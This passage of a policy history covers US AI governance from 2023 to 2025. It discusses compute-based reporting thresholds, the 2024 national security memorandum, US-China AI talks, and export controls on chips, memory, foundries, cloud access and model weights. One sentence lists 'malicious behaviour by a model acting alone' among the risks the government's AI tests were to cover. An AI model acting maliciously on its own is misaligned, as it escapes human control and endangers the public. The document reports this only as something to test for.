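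BIS answered in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is a trivial amount of work for a company that can run 50,000 H100s. The main threshold put the burden on large companies, since a start-up with a smaller model would have had nothing to report.

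A company could reach the biological threshold with 100 H100s in a month, and one start-up went well past it when training ESM3. BIS had not yet said what it would ask such companies in its separate survey. The main threshold would also have covered smaller companies over time as computing became cheaper, unless officials raised it. Biden had told Commerce to update the limits regularly, but a later administration might not have done so.

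The worry about trade secrets was more reasonable, since the reports would have described unreleased models and how their developers protected them. The Defense Production Act forbids officials from disclosing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence, but hackers could still steal it from the government's files.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

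The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Mehra called the thresholds "artificial". Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and training methods let developers get more ability from the same amount of computing. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by using more computing for each answer, which does not count towards a training threshold.

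OpenAI's o1 relied on this last technique. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows the gains in efficiency. It uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about a thirtieth of the reporting threshold, yet V3 competed with the leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek, as a Chinese company, had no duty to report, but an American developer could have used the same methods.

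Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. More computing tends to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins. Outsiders can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. Tests of dangerous abilities lack these advantages because there is nothing to test until training is under way. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should use computing to decide which models to examine, then use the results to decide what precautions to require.

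Section 4.2 mostly followed this approach, since developers whose models passed the threshold only had to answer questions. Catching a harmless model would therefore have done little harm. Missing a dangerous one was the greater risk, and it grew as developers became more efficient. Raising the threshold to spare smaller companies would have increased that risk. Officials would eventually have needed a second test, based on what models could do. BIS instead used the same number more widely. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the January 2025 export rule for model weights also adopted a computing threshold.

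### Reports without a power to stop

Other critics thought the government was asking for too little. In September 2023, before Biden signed his order, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license developers of the most advanced models. Congress did not pass such a law.

Much of the later criticism targeted the voluntary commitments. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, told a Senate committee that they were positive steps but not enough (Harris (2024)). As an example, he said that Facebook reduced the number of viral videos people saw in 2018 and lost the audience to TikTok. A company that acts responsibly alone may lose customers to less responsible competitors. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, also wanted binding regulation, according to Hindi (2024), in *Hickok*. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit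 that tests AI models, told Transformer that the country would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

The compulsory reports would have stopped companies from choosing what to tell the government, but companies would still have decided which models to release. If a company reported that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, section 4.2 gave officials no way to delay its release. The public might never have learned of the result, because the reports were confidential.

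Bullock saw the reports as a necessary first step. Most proposals for stricter regulation require officials to judge safety information from developers, and BIS would have learned to do this by collecting the reports. Officials could also have used other laws to act on what they learned. A law firm, in an analysis published by Mondaq (2023), expected the reports to help Commerce refine its export controls. But export controls can keep a model's weights from going abroad without preventing the model's release to Americans.

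A licensing system to close this gap would have required a new law. The Trump administration worked within the same limit in 2026, when it issued a scaled-back order on vetting AI models, as CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports.

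## 2024: whether the chip rules and AI safety policy fitted together

By 2024 the Biden administration was blocking China from buying the best AI chips. At home it had surveyed the developers of the largest models and tested a few models with the developers' consent. Officials presented the two policies as parts of one strategy. Critics thought the policies conflicted, because a country that believes it is in a race is unlikely to accept delays for safety checks and has little hope of cooperating with the rival it is restricting.

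### The official case

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. Sullivan explained it the same day to officers at the National Defense University in Washington. His speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), is the fullest official account of how the policies fitted together.

He started from uncertainty about how fast AI would improve. Some experts had told him that it would keep improving exponentially, perhaps transforming the world within the decade. Others expected progress to slow, which would give the advantage to whoever made the best use of existing systems. To be ready for both, the government had to keep the country ahead in building AI and also get its own agencies to use it quickly.

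In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden argued that American leadership would let like-minded countries work together to limit accidents and misuse. Chip limits that slow a rival also give American developers more time to test their models before the rival catches up. If they are a year ahead, they can spend three months testing a worrying model and still be nine months ahead, whereas the same tests would use up a three-month lead.

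In the speech, Sullivan argued that safety helps a country adopt AI faster, because "uncertainty breeds caution" and officers who do not trust a system are slow to try it. He compared AI to the early railways, where safety standards let trains run at higher speeds. He also thought that foreign customers would not adopt American AI unless they trusted it, so safeguards at home would help American companies compete with Chinese ones abroad.

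After leaving office, Sullivan (2026) also argued in *The Tech High Ground*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, that greater technological capacity would give the United States more leverage to secure agreements on managing risk.

The two arguments about speed are hard to combine. In one, safety measures take time, which the country's lead provides, while in the other they save time. Both can be true of different safeguards. A reliability test may persuade an army to adopt a system sooner, while holding back a model that could help build a biological weapon causes delay. But Sullivan spoke of extending the lead, and he did not say how much of it the country should be willing to give up for caution.

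The American lead over China in AI may also have been too small to allow extra time for safety work. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

### What the memorandum ordered

The memorandum, also known as NSM-25, covered the national security systems that the March 2024 rules for federal agencies had left out.

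Much of it was about adopting AI faster. Biden gave the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group was to propose ways to speed up purchases and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. He also told agencies to approve AI systems for national security use more quickly, share computing resources and consider the needs of large-scale AI when building data centres.

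Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities to help agencies spot foreign threats to AI developers and chipmakers. Officials had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the ways a foreign power might disrupt them. The committee that screens foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would give outsiders access to training techniques or model weights.

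The AI Safety Institute became the government's main point of contact with AI developers on testing. Biden gave it 180 days to test at least two leading models before release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behaviour by a model acting alone, and whether a model could automate the building of other dangerous models. The institute had just tested one of Anthropic's models and was to finish testing OpenAI's o1 by December, so meeting the target required little beyond its existing work. The plans for classified tests were newer, with the National Security Agency to develop ways to test models' hacking skills and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

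If the institute found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it could only tell the developer and recommend precautions.

Officials issued a companion document with rules for the agencies' own use of AI, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). They prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile or track people solely because they exercised legal rights such as free speech
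- unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion or similar characteristics
- infer a person's emotions, except for a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting staff
- infer religion, race, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
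- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- publish intelligence analysis based solely on AI without warning the reader
- remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

Several of these bans are weaker than they look. Two cover only conduct that was already unlawful, and the word "solely" lets an agency track a protester if it has any other reason. The limits on immigration decisions and nuclear weapons go further because they reserve particular decisions for people.

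A second list covered "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometric data or labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Agencies had to assess the risks of these uses, test the systems and make particular people accountable for the decisions. As in the civilian rules, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard, for up to a year at a time. Agencies had to publish only the number of waivers they granted. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Defense Department policy.

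The safeguards for high-impact uses were not due until April 2025, after Biden had left office. Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with one that revoked some of Biden's restrictions and again told agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), accused Biden of "ideological mandates" and of making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The complaint about suppliers seems inconsistent with Biden's memorandum, which told officials to seek a wide range of AI systems and a competitive market.

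### Talks with China

Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks on AI risk. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), the American team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which also ran the chip controls. Tarun Chhabra, one of the American team's two leaders, had explained the tests for choosing export controls shortly before the first chip rule. China sent officials from six bodies, including its foreign and science ministries and its internet regulator.

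The first official US-China dialogue on AI produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The Americans raised China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese complained of "restrictions and pressure", PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported. The two sides also wanted different forums. China's State Council reported that the Chinese delegation had called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, while the United States was also working through the G7 and its own declaration on military AI.

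The presidents went a little further in Lima on 16 November. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently.

At a briefing afterwards, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused to sign a multinational text on the same subject in Seoul a few months earlier. Sullivan said the agreement was the first such statement by the two countries (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and he presented the agreement as a basic principle to build on.

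The statement required no new concession from the United States, because its own agencies had been under a similar rule for three weeks. The presidents did not define human control or provide a way to check it. A promise not to automate the launch decision also leaves room for AI in the systems used to warn a president of an attack. But China had accepted a principle that it had declined to endorse in Seoul, which gave the two governments a rare point of agreement on AI.

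### Race language and safety rules

In a speech the day before Biden signed the memorandum, Sullivan admitted that the strategy involved "choices and trade-offs" (Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*). Every government gives up some of one aim to get more of another, so a trade-off does not prove incoherence. The more serious charge is that one policy defeated the purpose of the other, or that officials justified both policies with claims that could not both be true.

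Abiri argues that once politicians describe AI as a contest for national survival, any rule that might slow developers looks unpatriotic. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting approach of trying to win first and deal with the dangers later. His examples come from both parties and include Biden's farewell address, in which the president called for safeguards and also said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI.

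Supporters of the memorandum did read it as a document about a race. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought it showed that the administration took seriously the threat of losing the global AI race. Sullivan had closed his speech to the officers by promising that together they would "win the competition for the 21st century".

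The best reply is in his later essay, where he rejected the image of a race to a finish line and wrote that people who think safety holds the country back "have it backward". His argument is convincing for buyers such as the armed forces, who have reason to want a system tested because they suffer if it fails. It is less convincing for harms to other people, because a company whose model helps a stranger plan a cyberattack may lose few customers over it, and a rival that skips the test can release its model sooner. The railway comparison has the same weakness, because the railways' customers were themselves at risk in a crash.

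Abiri shows that opponents of regulation relied heavily on the Chinese threat. There is less evidence that they got the idea from Biden's officials, and one of Abiri's own examples, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, dates from 2018, before Biden took office. Biden's language probably made the argument more respectable among Democrats. This was a political drawback of the strategy, not a contradiction in it, because officials who wanted to introduce binding safety rules later were helping to make the case against them.

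### Chip limits and cooperation

China's negotiators linked the two subjects when they used a meeting about AI safety to protest against the chip rules. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called it an "unrealistic fantasy" to suppress China and expect it to "dance to the tune" of the United States.

Events partly contradict this. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) recounts that in November 2023, about two weeks after BIS tightened the chip rules, China joined the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. The Geneva talks followed, then the Lima statement, and in 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. At the Lima meeting, Xi both complained about export controls and accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons.

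None of these agreements required either country to give up anything it wanted. A harder test would have been a limit on training or releasing dangerous models that both sides could verify. A country that is behind, and believes its rival is holding it back, has good reason to see such a limit as a way of making the gap permanent. Nobody knows whether China would have accepted one if the chip rules had not existed.

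Chip controls also give Washington leverage only if it is prepared to relax them in return for concessions, or if China expects to do worse without a deal. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the administration would keep the controls until the end of its term and urge the next one to do the same. The United States was therefore giving up some chance of deeper cooperation for a larger lead. A government can reasonably make that choice, but it is then hard to argue that the same controls give it leverage.

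### From the military balance to AI leadership

In April 2023 Sullivan promised that export controls would "remain narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance" (Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*). By October 2024 he described the controlled technologies as ones that would "define national security and strategic competition". In his 2026 essay he defended the chip limits as necessary for a lasting lead in AI, which he said would speed up advances in nearly every field of science and in military power.

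Sullivan had already called for the largest possible lead in September 2022, before the first chip rule, so the aim did not simply grow over time, and the narrow promise of 2023 is the exception. The administration gave both reasons throughout and chose between them according to the audience.

The memorandum suggests a way to reconcile them. Biden wrote that general-purpose models might replace many of the single-task tools that security agencies had used. If one model can analyse intelligence, find software flaws and plan supplies, a lead in general AI is also a military lead, and officials cannot control one without the other.

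The goal of leading in AI explains why the chip rules were so broad, but it does not fit the description of them as applying "narrowly". A military test limits what officials can control, because some technologies do little for an army, but almost anything that helps a country's AI industry would pass a test based on leadership in AI. The policies did not conflict here, but the public explanation was inconsistent, and it gave Chinese officials grounds to doubt American assurances.

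### How small was the yard?

"Small yard, high fence" was Sullivan's slogan for controlling few technologies but controlling them strictly. At Brookings in October 2024 he set out four questions for choosing them:

1. Is the technology fundamental to national security, or likely to become so?
2. Where does the United States have a clear advantage that competitors are trying hard to close, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
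3. Can competitors quickly find a substitute, at home or in another country?
4. How many allies would join the control and keep it up?

Sullivan said the yard of restricted technologies was small and that he was not looking to expand it "needlessly", which ruled out very little expansion. By then BIS had extended the 2022 chip limits to slower chips and more than 40 additional countries. The next day, in his speech to the officers, Sullivan previewed a policy on exporting advanced chips to the whole world. Further controls followed in December and January.

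Sullivan answered in Lima that the controls affected only a very small fraction of trade with China. Most of the expansion before October 2024 also stayed within the same field, as BIS closed loopholes that allowed sales of redesigned chips and purchases through other countries.

The list of controlled technologies grew slowly, but BIS had to deal with a fast-growing number of products, buyers and countries. Some of that growth was predictable, because a government that controls a product small enough to smuggle will always find another route to close. The four questions could have set a limit, particularly the third, since a control does less good once China can make its own substitute. But Sullivan did not say what answers would lead officials to leave a technology off the list or remove it.

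### Strict on chips, light on models

An American company needed a licence to sell an A100 to a Chinese university, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. But the same company could train a model on thousands of A100s and publish the weights for anyone in the world to download. Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024.

In the memorandum, Biden classed model weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to reproduce or use a powerful AI system. He told agencies to guard against foreign efforts to obtain them, but he did nothing to stop a developer from giving them away.

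The explanation is partly practical, since anyone can copy a published file, and partly legal, since the president had far more power over exports than over AI at home. But these reasons don't fully explain the exemption, because BIS chose to leave published weights alone when it required export licences for some closed ones in January 2025.

Defenders can also point out that a downloaded model is of little use without chips to run it on, but in 2024 that was a weak barrier. The 405 billion weights of Meta's model take up 405 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. That fits in the memory of five H20s, which Nvidia was selling lawfully in China. A Chinese company could therefore run a free American model on permitted American chips. Using those chips to train a successor on the same scale would have been much harder, and slowing that training was the main purpose of the chip limits.

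This charge comes closest of the five to a real contradiction. Officials could defend the arrangement while the best open models were clearly weaker than the best closed ones, because developers would then be giving away only what China could soon build for itself. If open models caught up, the government would be protecting closed models from theft while another American company released equally capable ones for free. Biden's officials set no test for deciding when open models had caught up.

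## 2024: controls on memory, chip factories and rented computing power

The 2023 rule restricted exports of finished AI chips to Chinese buyers. By 2024 Chinese companies had three other ways to get computing power. They could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and attach it to processors of their own design, or order those processors from a foreign foundry through a front company. They could also rent controlled chips in a data centre abroad, because renting a chip is not an export. BIS restricted memory sales in December 2024 and tightened the checks on foundry customers in January 2025. For rented chips, the Biden administration proposed only a monitoring rule, which it did not finish before leaving office.

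### TSMC chips in Huawei's processors

In autumn 2024 TechInsights, which had identified the SMIC processor in Huawei's phone a year earlier, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, then the most advanced AI chip that a Chinese company was selling in quantity. The firm found a die made by TSMC inside, although American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020.

The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List the following January.

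Lennart Heim, by then at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. American officials gave CSIS a figure of more than two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Both figures count dies, and each 910C, Huawei's next processor, uses two. The stock lasted a long time. TechInsights found TSMC dies and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in several 910C samples, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

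Heim thought TSMC should have refused the order, because the chip was plainly designed for AI and the customer was headquartered in China. In April 2025 Reuters' sources said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, since BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the forbidden sales. BIS had taken no public action against TSMC at that point.

### The memory control

A fast processor sits idle if its memory cannot supply data quickly enough. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Huawei bought its HBM mainly from Samsung. No Chinese company could yet make HBM2E, the version used in Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

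On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted HBM by "memory bandwidth density", which is a memory stack's speed in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. The threshold was 2, and every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. Typical figures for two older versions are:

- HBM2: 256 ÷ 92 = about 2.8
- HBM2E: 460 ÷ 110 = about 4.2

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that designers could have evaded a limit on speed alone by using more, smaller memory stacks. BIS applied a presumption of denial to Chinese companies, including their subsidiaries abroad, and extended the control to Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule. It made a narrow exception for stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which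 includes most HBM2. American and allied companies could send these stacks to certain packaging plants in China if they tracked the memory and reported any that went missing.

The control covered only memory sold separately. Nvidia's H20 remained legal because its memory was already attached to the processor, even though that memory, HBM3, was faster than the version Huawei was using. This exemption was consistent with the aim of stopping China from making its own AI chips, but it also gave Nvidia an advantage over Huawei, its main Chinese competitor.

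### Equipment and named companies

The same package added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Some of the machines make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between stacked memory dies. Without controls on these machines, Chinese companies could have bought them to make their own HBM in place of imports. Other controls targeted multipatterning, which exposes one layer repeatedly and had let SMIC reach 7 nm without EUV machines.

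Equipment that works for both old and new chips was harder to control. Since 2022, exporters had needed a licence to supply an advanced Chinese factory, but they often had to rely on the customer to tell them what the factory made. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had bought American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. Rhodium Group describes another method, in which a company built a factory for older chips beside an advanced one and joined them with a "wafer bridge".

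BIS responded with eight new warning signs that exporters had to investigate. Under one, exporters had to treat any factory physically connected to an advanced one as advanced too, unless they could show otherwise.

BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Most were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, including Naura, one of the largest. The others included chip factories, investment firms and Empyrean, a design software company. Exporters had asked for names because checking an order against a list was far easier than finding out what a factory was producing. CSIS thought the list would also help the Dutch and Japanese governments, which had fewer staff to assess licence applications.

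### Machines made outside the United States

The most far-reaching part of the package was a pair of foreign direct product rules for equipment. The 2020 Huawei rule had covered chips made with American machines, and the new rules covered machines containing such chips. An etching machine built in Malaysia without any American parts might need an American licence to go to China if its control chip came from a Taiwanese foundry that used American equipment.

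American tools were so common in chip factories that BIS told exporters to presume a machine on its list was covered if it contained even one chip. CSIS noted that this could apply to any chipmaking tool, including a Chinese one built entirely with Chinese chips, though Washington did not expect Chinese companies to comply inside China.

| | Rule for advanced equipment | "Footnote 5" rule |
|---|---|---|
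| Buyers | Anyone in China or another embargoed country | 16 organisations marked on the Entity List |
| Machines | The most advanced tools | A much longer list, including tools for older chips |
| Main exemption | Shipments from 33 countries, or from others with equivalent controls | Generally, shipments from the same 33 countries |

The 16 organisations included several SMIC subsidiaries, factories working with Huawei, and XMC, a YMTC subsidiary that was developing HBM. The 33 countries included Japan, the Netherlands and most of the European Union, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Under the rule for advanced equipment, a Dutch company could ship a machine from the Netherlands with only a Dutch licence, but would need an American one to ship the same machine from Malaysia.

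American toolmakers had also been moving production abroad. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* describes how one of the largest, Applied Materials, partly built machines in the United States and finished them in South Korea so that it could sell them to SMIC without a licence. In February 2026 BIS fined the company about $252 million, the most the law allowed. BIS decided that the machines had remained American, so it did not need the new rules to win the case. Under the new rules, toolmakers could no longer avoid the licence requirement by arguing that a machine was foreign, even if it really was made abroad.

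### The January 2025 foundry rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule for foundries on 16 January 2025, four days before Biden left office. Since 2023, foundries had been required to investigate an order from a Chinese company if the chip had HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists the weaknesses of that test. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceeded the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could also forbid a foundry from examining the design file.

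BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exported a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumed that it was a controlled data-centre chip. The exporter could overcome this presumption in three ways:

1. The designer was one of 33 approved companies, such as Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Until 13 April 2026, designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries also qualified if they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter. After that date they had to apply for approval.
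2. The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China, and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies confirmed the same.

The limit for chips without HBM was to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, which would allow for normal progress in products such as phone processors.

Foundries would still estimate the transistor count from the area of the die. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the limit of 30 billion corresponds to 333 square millimetres. A 300-square-millimetre die would pass with 27 billion transistors, but a package containing two of them would fail with 54 billion. Under the 2023 test, by contrast, a foundry had to count only the dies it made itself.

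Sophgo could not have used the first route, because its headquarters are in China. If it had wanted bare dies sent to a Chinese packaging plant, TSMC would have needed a licence, because BIS would not have accepted the plant's count of the transistors in the finished product.

Until April 2026, a front company based in Taiwan could still have posed as an independent designer. But the foundry would have had to fill out a questionnaire about the company, which asked whether a freight company was the final destination and whether anyone seemed to be overpaying. BIS would at least have had a record of the customer before millions of dies left the factory.

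### Rented chips and American investment

Under these rules, an engineer in Shanghai could still rent H100s in Malaysia or Virginia and train a model over the internet. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and the foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and certify their procedures to the department every year. They would also have to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Biden's 2023 executive order had provisionally set the threshold for these reports at 10²⁶ operations. Commerce could then restrict dealings with particular customers or countries.

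The proposal's legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Trump had ordered the identity checks on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Biden's order added the reports on AI training. The proposal was therefore designed around cyberattacks and was poorly suited to the purpose of the chip rules. It would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips, or a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's, which was about a thirtieth of the reporting threshold.

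Cloud companies objected to the cost and to collecting so much data about ordinary customers, some of whom might move to foreign competitors. In December, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) said Commerce might still revise the proposal by the end of the year.

The cloud rule was still not in force when Biden left office, and the reasons it stalled are not fully clear. Commerce was also finishing the memory, foundry and worldwide chip rules, and Raimondo had told her staff to expect to work until midnight on 19 January. On 20 January Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, including the instruction behind the AI reports, though his own order on identity checks remained in force. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in September 2024 to let BIS control remote access under export law, but the Senate did not vote on it.

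A Treasury Department rule restricted American investment, which can bring a Chinese company expertise and contacts as well as money. Biden had ordered the rule in August 2023 under the same emergency powers, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. It barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies developing certain advanced chips, quantum technologies or AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Investors in some less advanced projects only had to notify the Treasury.

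### Time to stockpile

In February 2024, soon after American commentators suggested that HBM would be the next target, CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM (working memory), reportedly began buying equipment to make it. Reuters reported in late July that the United States was likely to restrict HBM, and by early August Chinese companies were stockpiling it on a large scale, according to CSIS. BIS later gave companies until 31 December to comply with most of the new controls, including the one on memory.

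Equipment buyers had been given even more time. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography machines imported into China rose by more than 200 per cent between early 2022 and early 2024, while ASML's average worldwide price, excluding EUV machines, rose by about 20 per cent. Chinese factories were evidently buying more advanced models. The rise levelled off during 2024, which suggests that the Dutch and Japanese controls were having some effect.

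The administration's main defence of the delay was that it needed other governments to act too. Raimondo said in December that when she set the rules, she had to be sure that China could not simply buy the same goods from Japan, South Korea or Europe. This explains the delay on equipment well, since ASML and Tokyo Electron could have replaced many lost American sales. It is a weaker explanation for HBM, because the foreign direct product rule already gave BIS a way to restrict Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS still had reason to want South Korea's consent, because it would need the Korean government's help to detect evasion.

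### Companies that escaped the strictest controls

CXMT was not among the 140 additions, although it was one of only two Chinese companies that CSIS thought had a credible path to making advanced HBM. It had nearly tripled its output since 2022, to 200,000 wafers a month, which made it a valuable customer for foreign toolmakers. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government argued strongly against listing it. BIS was relying on the new equipment controls to hold CXMT back, but CXMT already had much of the equipment it needed, and EUV machines matter less for memory than for logic.

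XMC was on the list, but BIS let it keep buying equipment for older chips under a new licence exception. Sellers had to notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm every year that XMC was not using the machines for advanced chips. The exception let American companies keep some business, but it relied on sellers knowing what happened inside a Chinese factory. BIS had just issued eight warning signs because exporters so often failed to find that out.

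The package was also so complicated that BIS made a mistake in it. The new definition of advanced DRAM used figures from an industry roadmap that did not match real chips, so it missed some factories that BIS had meant to cover. BIS corrected the figures in January.

### Allied exemptions and American jurisdiction

The exemption for 33 countries left Dutch and Japanese companies free to sell whatever their own governments allowed. CSIS pointed out that the allies had not matched the American controls on components for Chinese toolmakers. Chinese factories still depended on foreign engineers to maintain the machines they already had. Rhodium Group described stopping that work as a core American aim in the negotiations. Germany was exempt even though it had so far resisted matching controls.

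BIS argued that the exempted governments belonged to the international export control agreements and had the legal power to control the equipment themselves. BIS could also withdraw an exemption, so the arrangement put pressure on allies while letting them make their own licensing decisions. Rhodium Group expected Japan and the Netherlands to respond by quietly tightening their controls.

Companies in countries without an exemption had a stronger complaint, since they could need Washington's permission to sell a machine they had designed and built at home. BIS justified this by pointing to the American technology used to make the chips inside. That link is real but weak when the chip is a small part of the machine. The practical argument was better, because without the rule foreign companies could have taken the sales that American companies had to give up. CSIS also suggested that South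 Korea might rather be subject to the American rule than pass its own, because China might then be less likely to retaliate.

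## January 2025: the worldwide licensing system for AI chips and model weights

At the start of January 2025, an American company could sell H100s to a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, provided the buyer had no parent company in China or another embargoed country. On 13 January, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced a rule that required a licence for the best AI chips worldwide, with enough exceptions for most ordinary sales to continue. The rule, known as the diffusion framework, also introduced the first export control on AI model weights.

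### Smuggling, huge data centres and slow licences

The first problem was diversion. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), again cited purchases through Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS had added countries to the controls in 2023, but buyers could still move to a country that wasn't covered.

The second concern was the size of the data centres that companies were planning abroad. Malaysia's capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of it. In the Gulf, the Emirati group G42 and its data-centre company Khazna had long-term plans for 5,000 megawatts. If these sites were filled with Nvidia's best chips, companies could train the most advanced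 models in countries where the United States had little control over who used them.

But BIS accepted that American developers might need to build large data centres abroad and store their models there to serve foreign customers.

The third problem was the licensing process. Since October 2023, buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any purchase of the best chips. The United Arab Emirates had spent months negotiating deals such as Microsoft's partnership with G42. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House promised simpler licensing for large and small orders, as well as measures against smuggling.

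### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Treatment of the best AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence for local companies that promise not to pass the chips on |
| Arms-embargoed countries | About two dozen, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of denial, as before |
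| Middle group | Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | Licence needed, with limits and exceptions |

BIS chose partner countries whose governments had measures to stop advanced technology from leaking and whose local companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies.

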